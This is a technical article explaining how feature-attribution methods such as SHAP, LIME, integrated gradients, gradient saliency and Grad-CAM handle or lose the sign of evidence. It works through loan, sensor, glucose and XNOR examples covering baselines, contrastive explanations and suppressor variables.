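# How feature-attribution explanations hide the balance between positive and negative evidence

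## What signed attributions are and how the sign gets lost

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual outputs of machine-learning models. A model takes an input with many parts, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the entries on a loan form, and returns a score. An attribution method gives each part a number for how much it contributed to that score. Developers use these numbers to check whether a classifier relies on something irrelevant, and a doctor or loan officer can use them to decide how much to trust a prediction.

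Some parts of an input often support a model's prediction while others count against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a patient for whom a model predicts flu. The doctor gets a short list with sneezing and headache in green, as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue in red, as evidence against it. Without the red entry, the rest of the list would still be accurate, but the doctor would not know that the patient's record contained any evidence against the prediction.

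Many explanations lose the balance between positive and negative evidence. Adding up attributions lets opposite effects cancel, and taking absolute values makes support and opposition look alike. Some methods set every negative attribution to zero before showing the result.

### Attribution, baseline, logit and completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input, or a set of them, that represents the feature's absence. Attributions need a baseline because people ordinarily assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The paper uses an all-black image as the baseline for image networks. For a loan model, the average applicant is a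 natural choice.

A feature's attribution is positive, or supporting, if the feature raised the score relative to the baseline, and negative, or opposing, if it lowered the score. Changing the baseline can therefore change the sign.

The score is usually a logit, the raw number a classifier computes for each class before the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. With two possible outcomes, a single logit s is enough, and the probability of the outcome it scores is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a positive logit favours that outcome.

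Many methods aim for a property named completeness:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline and aᵢ the attribution of feature i. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the whole difference between the model's outputs for x and x′. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) regards this as the closest thing the field has to a shared goal. But completeness constrains only the total. Attributions of +0.6 and +0.4 add up to 1, and so do +9 and −8. An explanation can therefore satisfy completeness exactly while its total does not show how much evidence there was on each side.

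### Five methods and their treatment of signs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, and here the features are the players:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The SHAP value of feature i is the average change in expected output when feature i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Both the changes and their average have signs, but if a feature raises the score in some orders and lowers it in others, these changes offset each other in the average. The average prediction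 plus the SHAP values of all the features equals the actual prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it amounts to completeness with the average prediction as the baseline output.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model around one prediction. It switches random parts of the input off, records the output for each altered copy, and looks for the weights w that minimise

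Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − w·z′ )² + Ω(w)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros for the parts still present, π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and Ω limits how many weights may differ from zero. The weights are the attributions, and they have signs. They need not add up to the prediction: according to Lundberg and Lee, LIME's default settings violate local accuracy, or a further property named consistency, or both.

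Whether LIME's signs stay visible depends on the display, and the original paper handles them in three ways. Ribeiro and colleagues draw text explanations as bars in two colours, one for each class. For photographs, they highlight only the patches with positive weight and grey out the rest. To select a few representative cases for an overview of a model, they use absolute weights.

Gradient saliency is older. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel and keep only the size of the response:

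Mᵢ = | ∂f / ∂xᵢ |

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest gradient magnitude among each pixel's colour channels. The result measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, regardless of direction. They wanted to find the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most, and they used the maps to locate objects in photographs. The absolute value was a reasonable choice because neither task required the direction. But the same map can mislead someone who reads it as a list of reasons for a classification, because it doesn't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

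Before the absolute value is taken, the sign of a gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score, not whether the pixel contributed positively or negatively to it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". The paper offers this as a possible reason why absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Smilkov and colleagues judged clarity by eye, as they had no ground truth to compare with. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white, they regard positive gradients as a positive signal for the class.

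This argument seems sound for raw gradients, but it does not apply to contributions. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's difference from a mid-grey baseline gives the dark ball a positive contribution, like the white ball's, because both its gradient and its difference are negative. The ball example is therefore no reason to discard the sign in methods that already include this multiplication.

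SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and the result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3. Smilkov and colleagues define the average over signed maps and treat the absolute value as a choice about how to display the result. Sarpong and Commey put the absolute value inside the average, and note that this version is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. Two people who report using "SmoothGrad" may therefore have lost the sign at different steps.

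Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, builds in both the baseline and the multiplication:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. The resulting attributions are signed and complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice, developers approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise them to check that the attributions still roughly add up to that difference. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they coloured positive attributions green and negative ones red on a retinal photograph. The rims of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative,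 so they concluded that the network concentrates on the boundary of a lesion. A map of magnitudes would have highlighted both rims and interiors without showing that their signs differed.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into stacks of coarse grids named feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one:

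L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, αₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The method weights each map by the class score's average response to it, adds the maps up, and keeps only the regions where the sum is positive. Some of the weights can be negative, so opposing maps already subtract from supporting ones before the ReLU is applied. Selvaraju and colleagues say they want only features with a positive influence. They expect the negative regions to belong to other classes, and they found that maps without the ReLU located objects less well. Localisation is again a legitimate aim, but anyone who reads the heatmap as a full account of the decision will miss the regions where the sum was negative.

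It is hard to tell from a method's name whether its output keeps the sign. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) sort the field into seven families and give one formula for each. Their formula for the gradient family has no absolute value, and their formula for the family that includes Grad-CAM has no ReLU. Sarpong and Commey give gradient saliency both with and without the absolute value. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lets the user choose between displaying absolute gradients and marking positive and negative ones separately. Anyone judging a finished picture therefore has to find out which final step produced it.

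### Two applicants with the same score

A hypothetical lender's model uses income, job tenure and debt. The average applicant has a logit of 0. Every $1,000 of income above the average adds 0.05 to the logit, every additional year in the job adds 0.1, and every $1,000 of debt above the average subtracts 0.1.

Applicant A earns 8,000 dollars more than average, has been in the job three years longer and owes 2,000 dollars more. Applicant B earns 38,000 dollars more than average, has been in the job twelve years longer and owes 26,000 dollars more. Both get a logit of +0.5, which gives an approval probability of 0.62.

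Because this model is linear, the methods that measure contributions produce the same values. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which for B's debt is −0.1 × 26 = −2.6. Integrated gradients returns the same figure with the average applicant as the baseline, because the gradient is constant. LIME does too, if it switches features off by substituting their averages and drops no weights. The raw gradients, however, are 0.05, 0.1 and −0.1 for every applicant, so a gradient map of this model contains no information about the individual case.

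| Applicant and display | Income | Tenure | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, signed | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| B, signed | +1.9 | +1.2 | −2.6 | +0.5 |
| A, magnitudes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B, magnitudes | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| A, clipped | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B, clipped | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.1 |

A reader who gets only the sum sees two identical, mildly favourable cases. The two applicants are equally close to a refusal, since another 5,200 dollars of debt would push either sum just below zero. But reducing debt to the average would help B much more. It would raise A's probability of approval from 0.62 to 0.67, and B's from 0.62 to 0.96. The sum hides this difference because B's 2.6 points of opposition cancel most of B's 3.1 points of support.

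Showing magnitudes restores the size of the evidence but removes its direction. B's chart now has debt at the top, with 46 per cent of the total. Debt is the feature that counts against the approval, but under a heading such as "most important factors in this approval", a reader will naturally conclude that it helped. A's chart is harmless because A's largest contribution is positive, so anyone who first tries the display on a few simple cases could easily miss the error.

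Clipping instead removes debt from both charts, so B looks like an excellent applicant, with 3.1 points of support and nothing against. A logit of 3.1 alone would mean a probability of 0.96. Heatmap software often then rescales the remaining values so that the largest equals 1, as *Saliency Maps* describes for Grad-CAM. Income becomes 1 for both applicants, while tenure becomes 0.75 for A and 0.63 for B. The two applicants look almost the same again, but now the charts omit the debt that separates them.

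### What "symmetric" can mean

Very different procedures can be described as treating evidence for and against a prediction symmetrically, so that description alone does not count in an explanation's favour.

SHAP and LIME keep the signs of effects, and each point of opposition cancels exactly one point of support. The net result doesn't show how much support and opposition went into it. This netting happens when someone adds up the features' scores, as with B's total of +0.5. It can also happen within a single feature's score, when the feature helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

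Magnitude maps plot absolute values, so −2.6 and +2.6 get the same shade. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) distinguishes saliency maps, which have no negative values and show where the important regions are, from attribution maps, which also show whether a region adds to the output or takes away from it. Taking the absolute value turns an attribution map into a saliency map, and the signs can't be recovered. In a linear digit classifier that Grabska-Barwińska trained, most pixels of a handwritten 6 were negative evidence for the class "1", which a saliency map would not show. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) left gradient saliency out of its comparison because the absolute value makes it impossible to detect positive and negative evidence. Bar charts that average absolute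 SHAP values over many cases also lose the sign, even though SHAP values are signed.

Grad-CAM keeps positive evidence and discards negative evidence. A related method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, assumes that the input contains no negative evidence and produces maps with only positive attributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that this assumption failed on the tasks it examined.

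Shapley values also satisfy a formal symmetry axiom, which is about treating interchangeable features equally and is unrelated to the sign of their attributions. As Sarpong and Commey state it, two features are interchangeable if adding either one to any set of other features changes the output by the same amount, and interchangeable features must receive equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove a similar property for integrated gradients. Two variables receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Suppose the lender's form had separate lines for salary and rental income, and the model added them. If the two amounts were equal for the applicant and also equal in the baseline, both lines would have to get the same attribution.

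SHAP satisfies the symmetry axiom, but that doesn't guarantee anything about the balance of evidence. The axiom applies only to features that play the same role. Income and debt play opposite roles, so swapping them changes the model and the axiom places no condition on the pair. Shapley values also still satisfy the axiom after someone takes their magnitudes or clips them, because equal attributions have equal absolute values and equal clipped values. They no longer satisfy completeness, since B's magnitudes add up to 5.7 and B's clipped values to 3.1, while the model's output is 0.5.

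### Replacing f by −f

We can test how a method handles signs by explaining the model f, explaining −f (the same model with its output negated), and comparing the results. In the loan example, −f is the logit for refusal, so the test compares the explanation of B's approval with the explanation of B's possible refusal. In a network with many classes, −f is the negative of one class score and does not equal the score of any other class, but the test works the same way.

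SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy the linearity axiom, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. If one model has weight −1 and the other has weight 0, every attribution for the first model changes sign. The attributions for B's refusal are therefore −1.9 for income, −1.2 for tenure and +2.6 for debt. LIME's attributions also change sign if the random samples are the same, because negating both the outputs and the fitted weights leaves the squared errors unchanged, and the penalty depends only on how many weights differ from zero.

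An absolute-gradient map does not change when the class score f is negated, because |∂(−f)/∂xᵢ| equals |∂f/∂xᵢ|. The same map is therefore the explanation for both the class score and its opposite. This is probably the quickest way to show that such a map cannot give reasons for a decision, though it may have other uses.

A clipped map keeps only the positive evidence for an output, so a second clipped map, made for the opposite output, shows the negative evidence. In B's case, the map for approval shows income at 1.9 and tenure at 1.2, and the map for refusal shows only debt at 2.6. Selvaraju and colleagues make this second map with Grad-CAM by negating the gradients and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. They present the result as a new kind of explanation, which highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. Subtracting the map for −f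 from the map for f, before any rescaling, recovers the signed map that the ReLU clipped. A second run cannot recover the signs if the maps show magnitudes, because f and −f then produce the same map.

The test detects when a method has taken magnitudes or clipped scores, but not when it has let positive and negative evidence cancel. A net score of +0.5 becomes −0.5 whether it came from 0.7 of positive evidence against 0.2 of negative or from 3.1 against 2.6, so a method can flip every sign correctly even if most of the evidence has cancelled out.

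| Method | Cancellation | Taking magnitudes | Clipping | Result for −f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Yes, across orders of adding features and in the total | Only in some summaries | No | All signs flip |
| LIME | Yes, in the fitted weights and in their total | When selecting representative cases | When displaying images | Weights flip; a clipped display shows the other half |
| Gradient saliency | No sum over features or colour channels | Yes, by definition | No | No change |
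| Integrated gradients | Yes, along the path and in the total | Only if the display adds it | Only if the display adds it | All signs flip |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, across feature maps before the ReLU | No | Yes, by definition | The other half appears |

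## Choosing the score, the class and the baseline that decide the sign

SHAP and integrated gradients both keep the sign of a contribution, but that sign depends on three choices the user makes before running either method: whether to explain a logit or a probability, whether to explain one class or the difference between two, and which baseline to compare the input with. Changing any one of these choices can turn a positive contribution negative, even if the model and the input stay the same.

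### Logit or probability

Softmax computes the probability of each class from the logits of all of them:

p_y = exp(o_y) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

Here o_y is the logit of class y and p_y is its probability. The sum covers every class, so a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability, if it raises competing logits by more. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor to class y. It satisfies

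1 < exp(ξ_y) < Σ over j ≠ y of qⱼ × exp(ξⱼ)

where ξⱼ is the feature's contribution to the logit of class j, meaning the change in that logit when the feature joins the rest of the input. The weight qⱼ is the probability of class j without the feature, given that the class is not y. The left inequality means that the feature raises the logit of y. The right one means that it raises the other logits by more, on a weighted average of exponentials. Theorem 2 of the paper states that the feature's contribution to the probability of y is then negative. To prove it, Cai and colleagues write out p_y with and without the feature, require it to be smaller with the feature, and cancel the term for class y that appears on both sides. The right-hand inequality is what remains.

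Suppose three logits all start at 0, and a feature adds 1 to the first, 2 to the second and nothing to the third.

| Class | Change in logit | Probability without the feature | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| Second | +2 | 0.333 | 0.665 |
| Third | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 |

For the first class, exp(1) is 2.72, and the average for the other two is (exp(2) + exp(0)) / 2 = 4.19, so the condition holds. An explanation of the first logit gives the feature +1, and an explanation of the first probability gives it about −0.09. The feature raises the other two logits by an average of 1, the same amount as the first, but the probability still falls because the exponential gives more weight to the larger increase.

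The result also depends on the other classes' starting logits. If the second logit had started at −5, the same three additions would have raised the first class's probability from 0.498 to 0.721, because the second class would have been too unlikely for its gain to matter.

Classes often share low-level features, so negative scores can appear in places that look wrong. In Cai and colleagues' integrated gradients maps, the negative pixels inside a handwritten 7 form a 1, and those inside a 9 form a 4. They argue that negative scores on the object don't necessarily mean the explanation is bad, which matters for their tests of explanations by retraining. In the maps alone, a pixel that weakly supports "7" would look the same as one that lowers its logit.

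Contributions to the logit do not shrink when the model is already confident, which is the argument for using it as the score. In a two-class model, a feature that moves the logit from 4 to 6 gets an attribution of +2, although the probability only rises from 0.982 to 0.998. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit in multi-class problems. But a logit in such a model is meaningful only relative to the other logits. A feature that adds 5 to every logit gets +5 for every class and changes no probability.

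Users see probabilities, which take the competing classes into account. But a negative contribution to a probability can mean either that the feature lowered this class's logit or that it raised another's, and a reader can't tell which. The conflict disappears in a model with two outcomes and a single logit, like the lender's, because the probability always rises with the logit.

### One class or a contrast between two

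Explaining the difference between two logits avoids much of the problem. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

o_a − o_b = log( p_a / p_b )

A positive contribution to this difference means that the feature raised the odds of class a relative to class b. In the example with three logits, the feature's contribution is 1 − 2 = −1 for the first class against the second, and 1 − 0 = +1 for the first against the third. Both signs are correct, because the feature is evidence against the first class when the alternative is the second, and evidence for it when the alternative is the third.

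According to research in philosophy and psychology, people who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?". *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) starts from this research. These frameworks are networks of arguments that support or attack each other, each with a numerical strength. In a toy example, the framework favours "zebra" for an animal that is striped and eats plants. The stripes explain why it is a zebra rather than a horse, and the diet explains why it is a zebra rather than a tiger.

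Yin and colleagues compute a contrastive attribution by subtracting a feature's attribution for one class from its attribution for the other. They prove that, among contrasts built from ordinary attributions of a reasonable kind, only subtraction meets three conditions. Swapping the two classes must flip the sign, a feature with no influence on the second class must keep its ordinary attribution for the first, and the contrasts of class a with b and of b with c must add up to the contrast of a with c. Anyone who has signed attributions for both classes can compute the contrast without running the model again. If the software has already taken absolute values or clipped the scores, subtraction no longer gives the right answer.

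Yin and colleagues tested whether a contrast helps to find bias by adding bias to the labels in a dataset. They took 5,278 records of African-American and Caucasian defendants from COMPAS, a US dataset in which each defendant's risk of reoffending is rated low, medium or high. They relabelled 70 per cent of the African-American defendants in the low category as medium, and about 70 per cent of those in the medium category as high. They left the Caucasian defendants' labels unchanged. They then trained a small neural network on eight features, including race, age and the number of prior offences, translated the network into an argumentation framework, and computed gradient-based attributions.

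For one African-American defendant whom the network rated as medium risk, changing only the race to Caucasian changed the rating to low. Yet race had an attribution of just −0.0175 for "medium", the smallest in magnitude of the eight features. When the score for "low" was subtracted from the score for "medium", race had the largest attribution, 0.2764. Race must therefore have had an attribution of about −0.29 for "low". The ordinary explanation missed this bias because it left out the score for "low".

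Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 141 test cases and ranked the features by the size of their attributions, with 1 as the most important. The mean rank of race improved from 5.16 in the single-class explanation to 2.62 in the contrastive one. This is good evidence that a contrast can reveal an influence that a single-class explanation hides, but weaker evidence about bias detection in general. The 141 cases were those in which changing only the race turned a correct "medium" into "low", so the experiment does not show how often the contrast would raise a false alarm about a fair model. The planted bias may also have made the single-class explanation look unusually poor, because the relabelling moved African-American defendants both into and out of the medium category and so gave race opposing effects on that one score.

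A contrast can also hide evidence against both classes. In a simplified medical example from the same paper, a diagnosis of asthma counts about equally against antiviral and antibiotic treatment, so its attribution in the contrast between the two is close to 0. That is the right answer to "why antivirals rather than antibiotics?", but a patient who wants to know whether anything counts against antivirals needs the single-class explanation.

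The most useful comparison is usually with the class the reader expected, or with the runner-up if the reader had no expectation. If several alternatives are plausible, showing more than one contrast is safer than letting software pick one without the reader's knowledge.

### The baseline

Suppose a model's score rises linearly by 2 as a pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), and in the input image that pixel is grey, with brightness 0.4. With a black baseline, the pixel contributes 2 × (0.4 − 0) = +0.8. With a white baseline, it contributes 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. The sign changes because the pixel is brighter than black but darker than white.

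Sarpong and Commey cite work by Pascal Sturmfels and others in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline gave different signs for most features of the same input. Sarpong and Commey consider this a failure only if someone leaves the baseline unstated or presents one result as canonical. That seems right, since the two baselines address different questions. But someone who receives a single red and green heatmap cannot tell which question it addresses.

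A black image is a simple baseline, but integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so every black pixel scores zero. A black baseline therefore hides evidence that consists of a dark spot. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. For a table of personal data, an average baseline makes the sign easy to read as a comparison with a typical case, though the average may not resemble any real person. A specific reference, such as a patient's previous scan, suits a specific question, and its signs hold only for that comparison.

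SHAP users also have to decide how to fill in absent features. The marginal version draws their values from the dataset, ignoring the features that are present. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given those features. The two versions agree when features are independent but can differ greatly otherwise.

Gradients don't use a baseline, so the gradient in the pixel example is +2 even though the sign of the pixel's contribution depends on the baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input's difference from the baseline gives the right sign in a linear model, but not always in a nonlinear one. Suppose a model scores a patient's expected benefit from a dose x as 6x − x². The score is 8 at a dose of 4 and 0 at the baseline dose of 0, so the dose contributed +8. But the gradient at 4 is 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, and multiplying it by the difference of 4 gives −8.

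Integrated gradients returns +8 because it averages the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 4. Cai and colleagues describe the product of gradient and input as a special case of integrated gradients with a single observation, and here that observation lies past the peak of the curve. The negative gradient is still useful for showing that a slightly higher dose would lower the score, but it gives the wrong sign for the effect of the present dose.

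### Suppressor variables

Even when all three choices are clear, a negative contribution may not be evidence against the prediction. The main reason is that a model may use suppressor variables, which improve its predictions although they carry no information about the target on their own. Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised the problem for linear models in 2014, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out its consequences for many explanation methods in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023).

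Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, and a second measures only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3. With a baseline of zero, their contributions are +4 and −3. The second sensor, x₂, would read 3 whatever the signal was, yet its contribution makes it look like strong evidence against a high signal.

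| Contributions | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to zero | +3 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Relative to zero | −3 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Conditional SHAP | +3 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Conditional SHAP | −3 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The signal is 1 in every row. When the noise changes direction, x₂ becomes supporting evidence, and the sensor that detects the signal appears to oppose it. Conditional SHAP gives smaller numbers but doesn't remove the problem. It is computed here for independent, normally distributed signal and noise with mean zero and equal variance. Wilming and colleagues found non-zero scores for the suppressor with both versions of SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients. Ranking features by size doesn't help either, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

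*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part that age accounts for. An old patient's age then gets a negative contribution, and a doctor might conclude that old age protects against the disease. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex may be discriminating, or it may be using the attribute to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature, and the attribution doesn't show which. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about image watermarks. If a model uses a watermark only to cancel noise, "correcting" the model could make it worse for no benefit.

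*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example that clarifies what such a negative score means. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast does not affect who has it. Yet high carbohydrate intake gets negative Shapley values, because it could also explain a high reading. Under these assumptions, a reading of 130 means a 97 per cent probability of diabetes if the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, but only 21 per cent if the patient ate 60.

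A doctor who learns about the larger breakfast should become less suspicious of diabetes, because the breakfast weakens the evidence from the glucose test. The negative score is therefore correct about the model, and even about how to interpret this reading, but it would be a mistake to conclude that carbohydrates prevent diabetes.

When a suppressor is present, the net contribution is more meaningful than the separate positive and negative totals. If x₁ contributes +4 and x₂ contributes −3, three of the four units from x₁ are noise that x₂ removes, leaving a signal of 1 with no evidence against it. Showing the two totals separately exaggerates the conflict by making the evidence look almost evenly balanced.

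Several corrections exist, and all of them need information beyond the model itself. The Pattern method from the 2014 paper replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the sensor example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a simple model around one input, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that simple model's output among nearby training examples. In a synthetic test with 2,500 samples, LIME, SHAP and gradients all gave a suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal needs enough training examples close to the input.

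These corrected scores show which features vary with the output, not how the model computed it. Their signs can also be ambiguous. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applied the Pattern correction to brain recordings and then kept only the magnitudes, because class labels, model settings and correlations between brain regions could still affect the signs.

Looking at one feature at a time would avoid suppressors, but Martin and Haufe point out that it misses features that matter only in combination. If a prize depends on whether two fair coins match, neither coin alone is informative. Their method, cc-Shapley, keeps the combinations but calculates what would happen if someone intervened to set the other features instead of observing them. cc-Shapley gives breakfast a score of zero. In a second synthetic example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body-mass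 index look like evidence against diabetes, although on its own it was associated with a higher risk in the same data. With cc-Shapley, the sign became positive. However, users need to know which variables cause which to apply the method, and they often don't.

### How to state the choices

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the score, the baseline and the treatment of absent features. For the sign alone, a shorter procedure is enough:

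1. Write the question as a full sentence, such as "Why did the model rate this defendant as medium rather than low risk, compared with the average defendant?"
2. Name the score that matches it. Here that is the medium logit minus the low logit. If the question is about a single class, say whether the score is its logit or its probability.
3. Give the baseline and explain how the method fills in absent features. If the numbers are gradients, say so, and do not call them contributions.
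4. Repeat the calculation with one other reasonable baseline and, if there are more than two classes, one other contrast. Mark every prominent feature whose sign changes.
5. For each large negative contribution, check in the data whether the feature is related to the target on its own. If it isn't, or if the relation runs the other way, describe the feature as one that lowered the score given the other features, and don't call it evidence against the outcome.

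## Finding evidence that cancels inside SHAP, LIME and integrated-gradients scores

A score close to zero can mean that the model hardly uses the feature. It can also mean that the feature raises the output in some contexts (sets of other features that are present) and lowers it in others, so the effects cancel in the average.

Mohammadi (2026) gives an example of such offsetting in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*. Mohammadi asked Muse Glimmer, a language model from Meta, to choose between two flights, and measured how ten small prompt edits changed the logit of the cheaper one. Putting both flights on one line raised the logit by 0.38 when it was the only edit, but lowered it by 0.38 when the other nine were already in place. The Shapley value of this edit was −0.08, so anyone who saw only that number would conclude that the layout made almost no difference.

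### XNOR and SHAP

The simplest case is the XNOR function, which outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. With the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), switching on x₁ first changes the output from 1 to 0, and switching on x₂ afterwards changes it back to 1.

| Order | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | −1 | +1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | +1 | −1 |
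| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

A function that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1 gets the same two zeros. In *CAFE*, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) built XNOR as a small neural network and found that five established methods, including integrated gradients, gave both features a score of zero. One of the five, a version of DeepLIFT designed to reveal cancelled effects, failed here because the two features cancel symmetrically.

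The exact zeros depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a set of background cases in which all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.5. Adding either feature first leaves the expected output at 0.5, and adding it second raises the output to 1, so each feature gets +0.25. A feature that scores zero against a single baseline can therefore get a nonzero score against a varied background, although +0.25 doesn't show that the feature's effect can change direction.

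### (x₁ − x₂)² and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs a function that also accepts values between 0 and 1. On binary inputs, (x₁ − x₂)² equals 1 minus XNOR, and its gradients are

∂f/∂x₁ = 2(x₁ − x₂), ∂f/∂x₂ = −2(x₁ − x₂)

On the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so both gradients are zero at every step and both attributions are zero. Since no positive and negative gradients cancel along this line, recording them separately would still give only zeros. The Shapley calculation leaves the line because it changes one feature at a time, and it gives +1 for whichever feature changes first and −1 for the other.

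The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ matches the previous function at all four corners but differs between them. Its gradient for x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which falls from +1 to −1 along the line. The first half of the line contributes +0.25 and the second half −0.25. Integrated gradients again returns zero, but this time there are positive and negative contributions to separate. Whether the cancellation appears along the path therefore depends on how the model behaves between the inputs of interest.

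*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows this cancellation in a neural network for XOR, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gave the input (1,1) the same attributions as (0,0). At (1,1) the two features had offset each other, while at (0,0) there was nothing to explain because the input was the baseline itself.

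Similar cancellation can happen in photographs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the direction of influence on a prediction varies more for background regions and textures than for the object, so signed averaging suppresses them. In deletion tests, removing regions to which the signed map gave little or no attribution still changed the output.

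### LIME and its kernel

Suppose LIME fits a linear model to the four XNOR inputs and gives each the same weight. The coefficient of x₁ is then the average output with x₁ on minus the average output with x₁ off, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The same holds for x₂. The fitted model predicts 0.5 for every input and explains none of the variation, so a poor fit is a sign that small coefficients may not mean the features are irrelevant. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derives a similar result for photographs. With a wide kernel, the coefficient of an image patch is proportional to the average output with that patch present minus the overall average.

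LIME's weighting function, or kernel, normally favours copies close to the original. Suppose that switching off a feature multiplies a copy's weight by r. The copy (1,1) then has weight 1, the copies with one feature off have weight r, and (0,0) has weight r². Weighted least squares without a penalty gives each feature the coefficient

w = [ (+1) + r × (−1) ] / (1 + r) = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

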